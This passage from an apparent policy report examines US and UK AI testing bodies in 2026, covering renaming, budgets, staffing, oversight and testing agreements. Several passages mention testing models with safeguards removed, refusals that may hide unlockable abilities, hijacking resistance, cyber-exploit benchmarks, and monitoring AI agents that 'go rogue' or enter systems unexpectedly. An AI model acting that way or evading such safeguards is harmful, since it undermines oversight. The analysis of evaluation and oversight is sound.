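This comparison also shows a limit of reading mandates, because the task list did not reflect the big changes in the centre's leadership and publishing in 2026. Later, on 24 November, the centre asked for public comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system, for instance to carry out a cyberattack. The draft is evidence that work on evaluation methods continues under the new vocabulary. But it only covers how to run tests, so it doesn't settle whether the centre has resumed publishing results.

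### The order on "super intelligence"

The new vocabulary comes from Trump's Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026. For now, the order keeps the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, which Business Today summarises as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. That definition covers both spam filters and the most capable frontier model.

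The order has had almost no legal effect so far. In *What's In A Name?* (2026), a commentary for companies, the law firm Arnold & Porter explains that the order changes no statute, places no duty on private parties and contains no penalty. Trump's public statements have gone further than the order. On 8 October he posted that the White House regarded people who still said "Artificial Intelligence" as "THE ENEMY". In late November, according to *ஏஐ-க்கு விடைகொடுத்து எஸ்ஐ-க்கு வரவேற்பா?* in the Tamil daily Maalaimalar, he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon make the new term mandatory. The commission had proposed no such rule by then, and the September order doesn't bind independent regulators. In Bauer and Knill's terms for policy dismantling, this looks like symbolic action, because the announcements go well beyond any actual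 rule.

One part of the order could have real effects. It gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to send Trump draft legislation for a new federal definition. The instruction, as reproduced in Hindustan Times, leaves open whether the new definition should "modify, expand upon, or otherwise supersede" the existing one. The 60 days ended on 28 November. As of 4 December, neither the White House nor Congress appears to have published a proposal. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because he only had to send the draft to Trump, and the order doesn't require anyone to publish it.

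A proposal, if one appears, could change legal duties, since many statutes depend on the definition. If Congress limited the term to systems that match or exceed human experts, an ordinary program that ranks job applicants could fall outside laws that now cover it, without anyone amending those laws individually. A broader definition would have the opposite effect. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* warns that federal terms may also diverge from those in state laws and international standards. Only Congress can change the statutory definition, so until it acts the order remains a reframing.

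Counting mentions of "artificial intelligence" on federal websites is a popular research method, but the order makes it unreliable. The count will show a steep fall in autumn 2026, even though the amount of work did not fall. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is a topic page first published nine years before the order and last modified on 30 September 2026, the day after Trump signed it. NSF's *Super Intelligence* now describes the US National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's academic research, as a major funder of "SI research". Searching for both terms solves part of the problem. For older texts, observers need archived copies, because an agency can put new words on a page that still carries its old date.

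### Testing the summit declarations

A summit declaration is a joint text that governments issue at the end of a meeting. It creates no legal duties, but it can contain a promise that outsiders can check later. Such a promise specifies an action, who will carry it out, a date, and a way to check whether it happened. The list of signatories shows who made the promise.

The table applies these questions to four summits. The last row instead covers the steps that the White House and the companies in its voluntary accord agreed to on 3 December 2026, as CNA reported them.

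| Text | Signatories | Action | Owner | Date | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Identify shared risks and build policies for them | All signatories jointly | Only a further meeting in 2024 | None |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Work out thresholds at which a model's risks become severe | Governments, with companies and researchers | Before the Paris summit | None |
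| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the US and UK | Widen access to AI and launch a platform for AI in the public interest | The platform's founding members | None for most aims | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and international organisations, including the US and China | Voluntary initiatives on access, skills and trustworthy AI | Whoever joins each initiative | None | None |
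| Accord follow-up, December 2026 | Six companies | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, set minimum internal standards | Each company | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | The auditor and a committee of the board |

Bletchley is the summit people most associate with AI safety. Its declaration was new in that governments that rarely agree on technology, including the United States and China, accepted in writing that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm. But the declaration set out little concrete work. The summit's most lasting result was probably the scientific review that became the International AI Safety Report, which came from a separate agreement at the meeting.

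The ministers at Seoul came closer to making a promise that could be checked. They set themselves the task of defining thresholds for severe risk and wanted progress before the next summit. Nine months later, the Paris statement contained no thresholds. An observer can record a shortfall against what the ministers promised, which isn't possible for most of what governments declared at Bletchley. The companies that attended Seoul made their own pledges, which need separate treatment because each company can be held to its own text.

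The Paris summit's subject changed along with its title. The statement was mainly about access, sustainability and the public interest, though it also praised the safety work of the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Britain's refusal to sign shows why an observer should find out why a signature is missing. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Three days later, it showed the same emphasis on security by renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

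The New Delhi declaration had far more supporters than the Bletchley declaration but committed them to less. The two are probably connected, because a government gives up little by endorsing a voluntary initiative it need not join. A long list of signatories is therefore poor evidence of commitment unless one also considers what they agreed to do.

The accord with the companies does best on this test, even though it comes from an administration that removed "safety" from the name of its testing centre. By the end of 2026, each of the six companies is to have an internal team, an outside auditor and an announced process for monitoring whether its models enter computer systems in unexpected ways. An observer can look for all three on 1 January 2027. The weakest part is the auditing, because each company hires its own auditor and CNA mentions no duty to publish the findings. Even so, Arnold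 & Porter warns that a company that breaks a public commitment may face legal action for deceptive practices or for misleading investors.

Ranking the documents by how often they use the word "safety" would nearly reverse the order, putting Bletchley's declaration far ahead of the accord and its dated steps. That count would be useful for seeing which subject the drafters wanted readers to notice, but an observer couldn't learn from it who has to do what, or by when.

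The same reasoning applies to the international network of testing bodies. By the time it dropped "safety institutes" from its name, the phrase no longer described its British and American members, and the new name describes work the network was already coordinating. On this evidence, the change is a reframing. It would become a retreat if the members stopped running tests together or sharing their methods.

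### When words change the work

There is a good argument that names matter in themselves. A researcher who studies discrimination may not apply to a body called a security institute. Someone who needs a grant will describe a project in terms the funder seems to like, and may eventually choose projects to fit those terms. Staff who have seen a minister rule out a subject may stop proposing related studies. This can happen without any official ban, and the lost work never appears in a budget. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* makes a similar point about the American order, calling the change linguistic but adding that language affects how companies sell a technology and how governments regulate it.

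Some evidence already supports the narrower claim that official instructions alter agreements. In May 2026 the US centre announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, these built on earlier partnerships that the parties had renegotiated to reflect Commerce Secretary Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. But Lutnick's directives assigned actual tasks, so the case provides little evidence about the effect of a new name alone.

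The "super intelligence" order may also affect public opinion. Hindustan Times describes it as an attempt to improve the image of a technology that many Americans distrust, and mentions a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI. If the new term made people less worried, politicians would feel less pressure to regulate. But the term could backfire, because it may sound more threatening than "artificial intelligence". A survey could test this cheaply by asking a random half of the sample about rules for "artificial intelligence" and the other half about rules for "super intelligence".

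Effects inside an institution are harder to measure. An observer could compare job applicants' fields in the year before a renaming and the year after. Raters could classify old and new grant proposals by subject with the fashionable terms removed, so that a project with a new label but the same content would count as unchanged. Interviewers could ask staff in confidence which studies they had considered but decided not to propose. In each case, the observer would want to see the shift begin before any funding cut and find no similar shift at an institute that kept its name.

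Most renamings make a poor test because other things change at the same time. Lutnick gave the US centre a new name and new tasks on the same day. The September order is partly easier to interpret because it didn't change the definition or existing grants, but Trump announced his Super Intelligence Force five days later, and the testing centre has been in upheaval since. The National Science Foundation may offer a better test. If its applicants only replace one term with the other, raters who can't see the labels will find the same mix of subjects as before. If fewer applicants propose work on ordinary systems, such as software that ranks CVs, because it no longer sounds like what the foundation pays for, then the new term will have changed the research.

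## Counting money and staff

A testing body needs people and computing power to examine models, so a cut in either can be the first sign of a retreat that its mandate doesn't mention. Budget figures are public in Britain and the United States, but people often quote them without the years they cover. The best-known figure for the UK institute is the £240 million it received in 2025. If that covers four years, it comes to £60 million a year, 9% less than the £66 million planned for the year before, but if it covers three, it comes to £80 million a year, which is 21% more.

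### From a headline to a comparable figure

An observer needs five steps to make a published sum comparable with earlier ones.

1. Find the budget line. It should cover the testing body alone, without its parent organisation or the rest of a package.
2. Identify the stage. Ministers announce a sum, legislators approve one, and the body spends one, and the three often differ.
3. Convert to annual figures. Divide a multi-year total by the number of years, after checking which years they are.
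4. Adjust for inflation. Divide the later figure by (1 + the inflation rate), once for each year that has passed.
5. Compare with the workload, such as the number of models or companies the body has to cover.

Most mistakes happen at the second step. In US budgeting, an authorisation is a law that permits the government to spend a sum on some purpose, and an appropriation is a separate law that provides the money. Congress can authorise $20 million a year for a body and then appropriate $10 million, or nothing. The president's budget request comes before both, and Congress can ignore it.

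In Britain, a Spending Review sets departments' budgets for several years. Each year, Parliament votes on a department's totals in the Main Estimate and revises them late in the year in the Supplementary Estimate. The accounts then record the outturn, which is what the department actually spent.

Parliament's vote on a ministry's total budget does little to protect the funding of a small body within it. In a May 2026 memorandum, DSIT (2026) asked for a capital budget of £15.2 billion. The UK institute's £60 million was about 0.4% of that, and it appeared only in a table of research spending that the ministry described as context rather than a firm commitment. Ministers could therefore move money into or out of the institute without asking Parliament for a new total.

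### Which years the £240 million covers

The £240 million comes from the Spending Review of June 2025. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported the sum on the day of the review without saying what period it covered. The article began with a different sum, to be spent "over the next three years", so a hurried reader could easily have thought the three years applied to both.

The Spending Review's two budget periods are easy to confuse. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) set day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29 and capital budgets up to 2029–30, which is three years and four years respectively, counting from 2026–27. The longer period applies to the institute because British government accounts treat research and development as capital, and DSIT lists the institute under research and development. DSIT (2025) confirmed this in October 2025 when it published its research budgets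 year by year, with £66 million for the institute in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years.

The annual budget was due to fall by £6 million. Someone who assumed the funding covered three years would have calculated £80 million a year and reported a rise of £14 million.

In September 2026, an opinion column in the Indian newspaper Mint credited the institute with £240 million from the government in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million. Both figures are real, but the £66 million was for the last year before the £240 million in funding began. By the time the column appeared, the planned annual figure was £60 million.

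The planned £66 million also changed. According to the May 2026 memorandum, £60 million was £9 million, or 13%, below the institute's final budget for 2025–26, which must therefore have been £69 million. The cut is 9% against the plan. The final budget is the better baseline for judging the year-to-year change because it is the later figure, but neither figure shows what the institute actually spent. DSIT warned that its planned figures were a guide and would not necessarily match the accounts. The spending chart in DSIT's annual report for 2025–26, published in July (DSIT 2026), has no separate entry for the institute.

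A footnote to the ministry's October plan said the £60 million a year would "maintain current operations", and its annual report called the £240 million "continued investment". Its memorandum recorded a decrease and attributed it to the Spending Review settlement. All three descriptions could be accurate if the 2025–26 budget included one-off purchases, such as computing equipment, that the institute didn't need to repeat. Otherwise, the institute would have had to find savings or do less.

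These figures can't show whether the government cut the budget when it changed the institute's name, because the series begins in April 2025, about six weeks after the renaming. A comparison with 2024 would require a figure for that year on the same accounting basis.

### The further £120 million

In October 2026 the government reversed direction. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reported that the Budget on 28 October included it. The Treasury gave no period for this sum, although it specified "the next three years" for £23 million going to another body, the AI Economics Institute. Applying those three years to the £120 million would repeat the mistake of 2025.

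Until the government publishes the years, an observer can calculate the result for several possibilities, assuming that the £60 million a year continues.

| Period the £120m might cover | Extra per year | Annual budget | Change from £66m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 only | £120m | £180m | +173% |
| 2027–28 and 2028–29 | £60m | £120m | +82% |
| 2027–28 to 2029–30 | £40m | £100m | +52% |
| 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £30m | £90m | +36% |

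The institute's budget is going up, but the size of the increase is uncertain. The institute needed only £6 million a year more to return to £66 million, and £120 million would provide more than that unless the government spread it over 20 years or longer.

Governments sometimes call money "additional" when they have already announced it. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) treated the money for AI security as new and the money for quantum technology as repackaged. techUK, a trade association, had lobbied for a larger budget for the institute, so it had a reason to welcome the result. Its willingness to call the quantum money repackaged makes its judgement of the AI security money a little more credible.

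The observer also has to separate the institute's funding from the package around it. techUK counted more than £415 million for AI security in the Budget, 29% of which goes to the institute. The rest goes to a biosecurity initiative, a national cyber defence programme and a centre for finding weaknesses in computer systems. Professional Security also mentions £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue. If the institute later hands some of its work on biology or on such incidents to these new bodies, its budget could fall while Britain spends more on the same work.

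Anyone who checked the institute's budget in the summer of 2026 would have been right to record a cut. The same check in December shows a plan to raise the budget well above its 2025–26 level, although the institute may not have received any of the new money yet.

### Six American figures

At least six sums are in circulation for the US centre. They differ mainly because they belong to different stages of the budget process.

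| Sum | What it is | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| $10m a year | What Congress provided in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Appropriated |
| $15m | The centre's operating budget in fiscal 2026 | Appropriation plus half of a loan |
| $20m a year | The level in the bill H.R. 9363 | Proposed authorisation |
| $27m | The president's proposal for fiscal 2027 | Requested |
| $84m a year | A think tank's estimate for the centre's full list of tasks | Estimate of need |
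| About $100m a year | The estimate of the sponsor of H.R. 9363 | Estimate of need |

The annual appropriation is the best figure for comparisons over time. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that the centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the two previous years. The US fiscal year begins on 1 October, so fiscal 2024 ended before the centre lost "safety" from its name in June 2025, fiscal 2025 included the change, and fiscal 2026 began after it. The new name and tasks therefore came with neither a cut nor an increase in cash terms.

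The $15 million figure comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank that wants the centre to grow. IFP added the $10 million appropriation for fiscal 2026 to half of a $10 million loan that the centre was to use over fiscal 2025 and 2026. The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for better technology in federal agencies. IFP acknowledged that the loan predated the centre's current tasks and had a narrower purpose, but counted it because the work overlapped. It also described the appropriation as "up to" $10 million, so the $15 million total is a maximum.

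By IFP's method, the operating budget was $10 million in fiscal 2024 and $15 million in each of the next two years. The loan period ended on 30 September 2026. If Congress appropriates $10 million again and nobody replaces the loan, the budget will fall by a third without any legislator voting for a cut. Bauer and Knill would call that dismantling by default. An observer who followed only the appropriation would see no change over the four years.

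H.R. 9363 would give the centre a basis in law and authorise $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. Even if the bill became law, the centre would get the extra $10 million only when Congress appropriated it. FedScoop wrote that the bill "provides" the money, which is common shorthand for authorising it. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, has said the centre will need "closer to $100 million a year". He proposed an amendment to that effect in committee but withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

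A parent organisation's money can easily be mistaken for the centre's. According to IFP, the centre's $27 million request consists of an $11 million base and $16 million for new work, including rapid tests of frontier models and evaluations of Chinese ones. It is part of a $173 million request for NIST's work on critical and emerging technologies. Attributing the full $173 million to the centre would overstate its request more than sixfold. Similarly, treating NIST's $55 million for AI as the centre's own budget would make that $10 million budget appear five and a half times its actual size.

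The larger figure is still useful for tracking spending on writing standards. IFP points out that much of the centre's work overlaps with the AI work of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, so the laboratory's spending on standards should be counted too. The centre's own budget line is the better guide to testing before release.

Appropriations don't set a firm limit on what the centre can spend. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and IFP estimates that NIST's leaders can shift roughly 70% of it between purposes. Other agencies can also pay the centre to run evaluations. NIST could therefore make up for a small appropriation, or let the centre shrink despite a large one by making it share costs with other parts of the institute.

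### What the money buys

If prices rise by 3% a year, the US centre's $10 million in fiscal 2026 would buy what $9.4 million bought in fiscal 2024, a real cut of almost 6%. At 2% inflation the cut would be about 4%. In Britain, again assuming 3% inflation, £60 million in 2029–30 would be worth £53 million at 2025–26 prices, 19% less than the £66 million planned for 2025–26. If the extra £120 million arrives in three equal parts from 2027–28, the institute will have about £89 million in 2029–30 at the same prices, 35% more than the 2025–26 plan. Once the series is complete, an observer should replace these assumed rates with an official index, such as the GDP deflator that the British government uses for its own budgets.

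A general price index may understate the rise in a testing body's costs, which are mainly for specialists and computing power. IFP's cost estimates give some idea of what the American budget can buy. IFP puts a technical employee's salary at $195,200 and the full cost, with benefits and support, at about $350,000. It then adds 10% for other overheads, and on top of that 10% for outside contracts and 8% for computing. At those rates, $10 million a year would pay for about 22 people and $15 million for about 33. The centre's actual payroll may be larger or smaller.

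The number of companies that have agreed to testing is a rough measure of workload. The centre began with two, Anthropic and OpenAI, and had five after the agreements of May 2026. Its $10 million therefore fell from $5 million per company to $2 million, a drop of 60%, or 62% after adjusting for two years of inflation at 3% a year.

This doesn't necessarily mean a 60% cut in the quality of testing. The centre also writes standards and studies foreign models, so only part of its money goes on these five companies. It doesn't have to build new tests for each company, and IFP expects a good set to last for years without major changes. But running the tests is laborious, and the work grows with every additional model. Evaluators have to try different set-ups to find out what a model can do at its best, then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly or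 the test was faulty. The centre was probably under more strain in 2026 than in 2024, but this calculation can't show how much more.

Estimates of need compare a budget with the amount the work requires. IFP calculated that a limited centre, able to run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models and write baseline standards, would cost $26 million a year. A centre able to carry out every task the administration had given it would cost $84 million. The $15 million budget covers 58% of the limited version and 18% of the full one. The $27 million request would pay for the limited version, but the administration drew it up before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were released in spring 2026. IFP regards these releases as a marked advance in models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

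IFP consulted people at organisations that evaluate AI models and compared its staffing estimates with those of bodies such as the UK institute. People who do this work for a living may well think it needs many staff. The estimates also cover only one date, and without similar ones for 2024, when the centre had fewer tasks, the gap can't count as a retreat.

Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put the US centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of the UK institute's annual budget. That ratio depends on the British budget year and exchange rate used. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to $161 million, and at that rate £60 million is about $80 million, which matches the Associated Press ratio. If the British budget rises to £100 million, the US centre's $10 million will fall to about one-thirteenth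 of it without any American cut, so the gap is poor evidence of an American retreat.

IFP made the gap look larger still by comparing shares of total government spending. If the United States spent as large a share on its centre as Britain does on its institute, the centre would get $850 million a year. The calculation is a fair measure of priority but a misleading measure of need, because testing a given model costs about the same whatever the size of the government paying for it.

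### Headcount, vacancies and pay

In July 2026, DSIT reported that the UK institute had grown to more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 of the most advanced models. The staffing figure is a useful minimum for technical staff, but it leaves out managers, policy staff and administrators. DSIT gave no starting number, so an observer can't calculate the growth. The figure can't be used to work out salaries either, because dividing £60 million by 100 gives £600,000 per technical employee, most of which presumably pays for computing, research grants and other staff.

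An observer comparing staff numbers over time should use the same category at both dates and count employees, contractors and borrowed staff separately. IFP suggests that the US centre could fill some gaps by borrowing staff whose home agencies keep paying them. These people do real work, but their home agencies can recall them, and an observer who adds up several agencies' payrolls could count them twice.

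A body can also lose expertise while its headcount stays the same. If six of its 30 employees leave in a year and six others join, headcount is unchanged and turnover is 20%. If those who left were the only people who knew how to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, six new graduates cannot immediately replace them. Counting technical staff by field, and recording how long each person has worked at the body, would reveal the loss.

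Vacancies are harder to interpret. A government may leave a post empty to save money or to weaken the body, or it may be unable to find anyone. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, favoured the recruitment explanation at a House hearing in July 2026. He said that experts in testing AI models can easily earn more in private companies, and that he wanted the US centre to attract them for limited "tours of duty". He also said that the centre would benefit from more money, but didn't name a sum.

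Pay can help show why posts stay empty. The $195,200 in IFP's estimates is the top of the standard federal pay scale in Washington, but IFP notes that NIST has special authority to pay senior scientists more. If NIST has advertised the posts at the higher rates and still can't fill them, the problem is probably recruitment. If it hasn't advertised them at all, or has offered less than the rules allow, neglect or a deliberate decision becomes more likely.

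The Associated Press reports that the US centre has lost staff but doesn't say how many, so an observer can record only the direction of the change. Even with a list of everyone who left, an observer would need the size of the staff to calculate turnover.

### Changes of director at the US centre

Leadership has changed faster, with at least three people in charge of the centre within eight months. In April 2026 its new director lost the job within days of being hired. The next one resigned after a few months, and in November the head of NIST was also serving as the centre's acting director.

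Frequent changes of director can weaken a testing body before any cut appears in its budget. A company negotiating access to an unreleased model may have to start again with each new director, and an acting director with another full-time job has less time to argue for staff or defend an awkward finding. But short tenures can also result from bad luck or poor appointments. They become evidence of retreat if the post stays empty even though suitable candidates have been available, or if the body's work declines at the same time. In this case the centre's publications did stop that summer, though the timing alone doesn't prove that one caused the other.

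### Who reports to the White House, and who says so

Two news reports from autumn 2026, based on different kinds of evidence, describe a closer tie between the centre and the White House. On 12 October, CNA relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials there. They would report to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The Associated Press story about informal reporting followed on 8 November.

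| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Three senior officials are to move to the White House | An unnamed White House official, in The Information's report relayed by CNA |
| Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross in about April to help manage the centre | An unnamed senior Commerce Department official, in the same report |
| Officials now report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials who spoke to the Associated Press |
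| The centre changed directors twice and has an acting head | The Associated Press, as its own reporting, without attribution to an unnamed source |

Unnamed sources can be right, and the Associated Press said the anonymity was to protect current staff from repercussions. The two reports cite people in different positions, and their accounts broadly agree. But former officials may rely on what colleagues tell them, and a serving White House official has an interest in presenting the move favourably. Neither report includes an order or an organisation chart, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. Until a document or a named official confirms the arrangement, an observer can suitably record it as "reported", with the date.

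Some people fear for the centre's independence. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argued that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter, to be handled with discretion and secrecy, and that this would sideline privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

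Some evidence also supports the more favourable reading, that the centre will gain influence. The White House official cited by The Information said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. A test result matters more if the people deciding on a model's release read it in time. Kratsios, one of the two officials to whom the centre's staff would report, has also publicly supported a larger budget, which makes this reading more plausible.

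Both readings could prove correct, because a body can gain influence inside government and lose the freedom to contradict it in public. An observer could check the fiscal 2027 appropriation for the money. To judge independence, an observer could look for evidence such as a rule on who must approve a report before publication, or a finding the centre published that embarrassed the White House or a company close to it. For now, the reported change fits what Pierson called systemic retrenchment, since it removes no tests but could make later cuts easier.

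### The British institute's move to the prime minister's office

The UK institute moved closer to the prime minister a few months earlier. In July 2026, Andy Burnham's new government decided to abolish DSIT. According to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, Ruth Anderson, a parliamentary secretary, told the Lords that the institute would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. She also emphasised that the AI minister would now attend cabinet meetings.

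Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the Lords, worried about the disruption and estimated that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, during which AI companies release about three generations of frontier models. If staff spend that year changing payroll systems, offices and managers, a body can fall behind even on a full budget. The additional £120 million three months later can't fully make up for lost months, but it makes it unlikely that the government moved the institute to deprive it of money.

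Whether the institute became less independent depends on the baseline. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* (2025) said in June 2025 that the institute was about to become an arm's-length body, a public organisation with its own management at some distance from ministers. Compared with that expectation, moving into the prime minister's office makes the institute less independent. But a law firm's summary is weak evidence of a government promise, and Civil Service World described the institute in the same month as a directorate of DSIT. Compared with that earlier position, the move only changes which ministers the institute answers to.

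The move also changes where the institute's money appears. Its budget line should eventually disappear from DSIT's accounts, and the same sum, or a different one, should appear under the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Someone who checks only DSIT's accounts would record a loss of the entire £60 million. An observer can tell whether the institute lost money in the transfer by comparing the sum in the new department's accounts with the £60 million and the promised increase.

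## Checking testing agreements and what they produce

Even with enough money and staff, a testing body can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. In Britain and the United States, developers give this access through voluntary testing agreements. An observer can compare the terms of these agreements over time and count the evaluations the body publishes.

### The terms that matter

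Six terms largely decide how useful an agreement is.

- Access before release: testers who see a model early can report a danger while the developer can still fix it. After release, they can only warn people who may already be using the model.
- Time: a weekend is enough to run a few automatic tests, but not to find out what a model can do at its best.
- Safeguards: developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add separate filters. If testers only get the protected version, a refusal may hide an ability that someone else could later unlock.
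- Subjects: an agreement limited to cyberattacks gives no right to test whether a model helps with biological weapons.
- Publication: the developer may be able to delay or veto a report, and so may the government.
- Leaving: an agreement that a company can end overnight gives the testers little leverage. Private evaluators have the same problem, since AI companies can limit their access or stop using them, as the Associated Press points out.

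Two American assessments from the summer of 2026 show how much an assessment's results depend on time and access. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI, the US centre, ran the model on its own servers and completed its assessment on 8 July. The 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) covers nine tests of ability, as well as the model's safeguards and its resistance to hijacking.

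The centre and the UK institute had only a week to test Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and couldn't yet download it. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that they ran only selected cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. They estimated its overall cyber ability from a single set of 41 tasks, so the estimate was less certain than those for other models. A count of publications would record one evaluation for each model, although the first evaluation was far more thorough.

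### The US agreements from 2024 to 2026

The US centre signed its first two agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements were to give it access to each company's major new models before and after release, and the centre planned to suggest safety improvements in return. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The parties don't appear to have published the full text of any of the five agreements, so the table relies on the two announcements.

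| Term | OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Before and after release | Before and after release |
| Time allowed | Not public | Not public |
| Versions without safeguards | Not mentioned | Developers "frequently" provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards |
| Subjects | Capabilities and safety risks | Mainly capabilities and risks that affect national security |
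| Classified testing | Not mentioned | Possible |
| Right to publish | Not public | Not public |
| Leaving | Not public | Not public |

The May announcement also allowed evaluators from other parts of government to join the tests. Its statement about safeguards describes what developers often do, which is weaker than a promise that they will always do so.

The centre disclosed very little about the renegotiation of its earlier partnerships. NIST mentioned the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, but did not list the changes or name the companies. They were probably OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed the only earlier model-testing agreements the centre had announced.

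The directives suggest that national security became more prominent, but not that other subjects were dropped. Differences between two press releases also don't prove that the contracts differ. For instance, the 2024 agreements may already have allowed tests without safeguards, even though the announcement didn't mention such tests. The biggest gap in the public record is the agreements' terms on publishing reports, which would show whether a company could have blocked a report before the White House became involved.

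The May announcement later became hard to find, which is a good reason to save official pages on the day they appear. In June 2026, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a republished Wall Street Journal story, reported that White House officials had told the centre to remove the announcement while they completed an executive order. An early June copy of the news list on the centre's NIST page omits it but includes an evaluation from four days earlier. The text survives in a bulletin that NIST emailed to subscribers.

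Removing an announcement doesn't cancel an agreement. The GLM-5.2 assessment compares the Chinese model with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to an appendix, the centre tested the American models' abilities with their system-level safeguards switched off. The public can't get these versions, so both companies must have given the centre special access. The appendix doesn't date the tests, so some may have taken place before June. It contains no comparable evidence for Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI.

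### A dated count of evaluations

The next table lists the separately published evaluations that could be found for the two bodies, by the model that was their main subject.

| Date | Main subject | Developer's country | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | United States | Both, jointly |
| December 2024 | OpenAI o1 | United States | Both, jointly |
| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | China | US centre |
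| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | United States | UK institute |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | US centre |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | China | US centre |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | UK institute |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | China | Both, jointly |

The numbers are minimums. The British figures are especially likely to be too low, because the UK institute also publishes reports that combine results from many models.

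On this count, the US centre published two evaluations in 2024, one in 2025 and three in 2026. The total has risen since 2024, but the number devoted to an American model has fallen from two to zero. The last evaluation of an American model appeared in December 2024, a month before Trump took office and six months before "safety" was removed from the centre's name. The gap in such evaluations began before both events, although they may have prolonged it. With numbers this small, one more report would change the trend.

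The move towards Chinese models matches the centre's stated priorities. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre, including tracking competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries. The list also included the secure deployment of American AI, but didn't specifically mention testing American models before release.

American models still appear in the centre's publications because it uses them as a yardstick. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn known weaknesses in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. An assessment of the Chinese model therefore showed the public that an American model was much better at this kind of attack. In the Kimi K3 assessment, the two bodies gave only an average for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", so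 readers couldn't tell how any one company's model had performed.

The centre has always published only a small part of its work. In May 2026 it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements, some on unreleased models. Only two evaluations of American models, less than 5% of the total, had appeared as separate reports by then.

This makes a short gap in publication hard to interpret. Suppose the centre completes ten evaluations of American models in a few months, and each has a 5% chance of being published. The probability that none appears is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, even if testing has not slowed.

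### What had stopped by November 2026

The Associated Press wrote on 8 November 2026 that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Whether that is accurate depends on what counts as research, because the date of the latest publication found varies by type.

| Kind of publication | Latest found |
|---|---|
| Evaluation devoted to an American model | December 2024 |
| Evaluation of a foreign model | 23 July 2026, revised on 12 August |
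| Benchmark built with a company | October 2026, published by the company |
| Advice for developers | 16 October 2026 |
| Guidance on testing methods | 24 November 2026, as a draft |

The Associated Press appears to be right about model evaluations, since none is known between the Kimi K3 assessment and the AP story. It isn't right about advice to developers, because the centre and two security agencies had published ten practices for handling incidents with AI agents three weeks before the story, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes. The draft on testing methods came out 16 days after the story, with comments open until 22 February.

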